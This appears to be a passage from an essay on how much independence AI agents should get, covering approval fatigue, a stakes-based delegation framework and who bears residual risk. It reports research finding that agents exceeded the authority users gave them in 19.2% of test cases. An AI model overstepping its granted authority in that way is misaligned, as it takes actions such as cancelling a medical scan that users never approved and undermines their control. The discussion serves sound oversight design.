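The strongest argument for giving agents more independence is that constant prompts waste attention and lead to approval fatigue. OpenAI warns in the 2025 Spec that asking about trivial actions can train users to confirm every request automatically. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports this, since only about 14% of testers refused the dangerous command.

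A small calculation shows how asking less often could make an agent safer. Suppose a harness can ask the user about every action, and the user then stops 14% of the dangerous ones. Alternatively, it can ask only about actions that a filter flags. The filter catches half of the dangerous actions, and the user, who now sees few prompts, stops 80% of those. The total share stopped is

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

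which is nearly three times as many, with far fewer interruptions. With these assumptions, the filter would have to catch only about 18% of the dangerous actions to match the result of asking about everything (0.14 ÷ 0.8 = 0.175). If the user reads carefully either way, however, the filter makes things worse, because half of the dangerous actions never reach them.

Supporters of human control can accept most of this. Poor review is a reason to ask users about fewer, more important actions and to explain the consequences better, but not to deny them a say over a hospital scan. Even a check that usually fails stops some mistakes, provided that people don't rely on it as their only protection. Moving from approval to monitoring doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone who has seen an agent do 300 things correctly may not be watching when it does the next. Parasuraman and colleagues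 warned that people who supervise reliable automation can become complacent and lose track of what it is doing.

Avoiding delay is a stronger reason to let an agent act alone in some jobs, such as buying a ticket before the fare rises, but agreeing on a limit beforehand often solves this without giving the agent unlimited freedom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* reflects the same compromise, saying that agents should fill in missing details themselves but carefully control their real-world side effects.

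### Matching authority to the task

Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a more flexible answer. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, and argue that the amount should depend on the task. Three of the properties they consider are how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the result, and how easily someone can check it. Applied to the Friday request, the idea might work like this:

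| Step | Stakes | Can the user reverse it? | How can the user check it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List Friday's events | Low | Yes | Compare the list with the calendar | Agent acts alone |
| Decline the team meeting | Low | Usually | Look at the calendar | Agent acts alone |
| Move the supplier call | Moderate | Only if the supplier agrees | Read the message | Agent acts within set times |
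| Cancel the scan | High | Perhaps not for months | Say whether that is what they want | User decides |

The last row shows that an action can need approval beforehand even if it is easy to check afterwards. The user can easily see on Friday that the scan has gone from the calendar, but by then another patient may have the slot.

For larger jobs, Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing the work until someone can verify each piece. A request to "sort out our supplier problems" is too vague to check, but it may contain tasks that can be checked, such as finding every late delivery since June. They also say an agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions each part requires. If it asks a second agent to move the supplier call, it should give that agent access to the call, not to the whole mailbox. The October 2025 Model Spec similarly requires sub-agents to work under the same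 scope and to obey a request to stop.

The proposal fits the evidence from earlier cases better than a single level for a whole product does. Under a fixed level, the agent would either interrupt the user about the team meeting or be allowed to cancel the scan. But Tomašev and colleagues present a framework, not an experiment, so it is unclear how well agents would apply it. The agents in UnderSpecBench barely changed their behaviour when an instruction indicated that a mistake could spread, which suggests that builders shouldn't rely on the model alone to rate the stakes.

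Some ratings are hard for anyone except the user to make. A calendar entry that reads only "Dr Reyes, 11:00" could be a routine check or an appointment to hear the result of a cancer test. A fixed rule that every medical appointment needs approval would cover both, though the agent would sometimes ask needlessly. The agent wouldn't recognize "Reyes, 11:00" as a medical appointment, so it would still need to ask about anything it can't identify.

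Working out the stakes, permissions and checks for every small errand could also take longer than doing it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that simple, low-stakes tasks may not need the full process. A builder could rate common actions once, as the table does, and assess only unfamiliar ones in more detail.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about risk

This disagreement is partly factual, because people who expect agents to stay within their instructions will tolerate more independence than people who expect them to overstep. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test cases, according to SmarterArticles. That is too often for unsupervised work with serious consequences. But the rate depends on how the researchers chose the cases, so it doesn't predict how often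 an agent will overstep in a task such as clearing a calendar. A company could find out how its own agents behave by trying different approval rules on the same work, counting the harmful actions and needless questions, and measuring the time people spend answering.

Even with better data, people would still have to decide who should carry the remaining risk. Suppose everyone agreed that an agent acting alone would wrongly cancel one medical appointment in 1,000. A user who saves two hours a week might accept that rate, while a patient with a serious illness might reject even one in 10,000. If an administrator has turned on auto-approval for the whole company, both get the same setting, although only the patient risks missing a scan.

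Other people can also lose out without having agreed to anything. If the agent leaves the scan in place and the user doesn't turn up, the hospital loses an hour on the machine and another patient waits longer. The earlier calculation counted only the user's loss, the $50 fee. If the empty slot costs the hospital and the other patient $500, the agent would need to be about 80% sure that the user wants to cancel, instead of 97.6%. An agent that works only for its user would ignore the difference. OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells models to prefer approaches that also minimize disruption to non-users, but doesn't say how to weigh their losses against the user's.

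Mitchell and colleagues focus on the harm that greater autonomy can do to people, while the argument from wasted attention is mainly about the burden of supervision on the user. Someone could accept every factual claim on both sides and still have to decide whose losses count for more. In practice, the law can influence how developers make that decision. If developers had to pay when their agents cancelled appointments without permission, they would have a financial reason to make the agents ask first. If users bear the loss, developers may profit more from selling agents that ask less.
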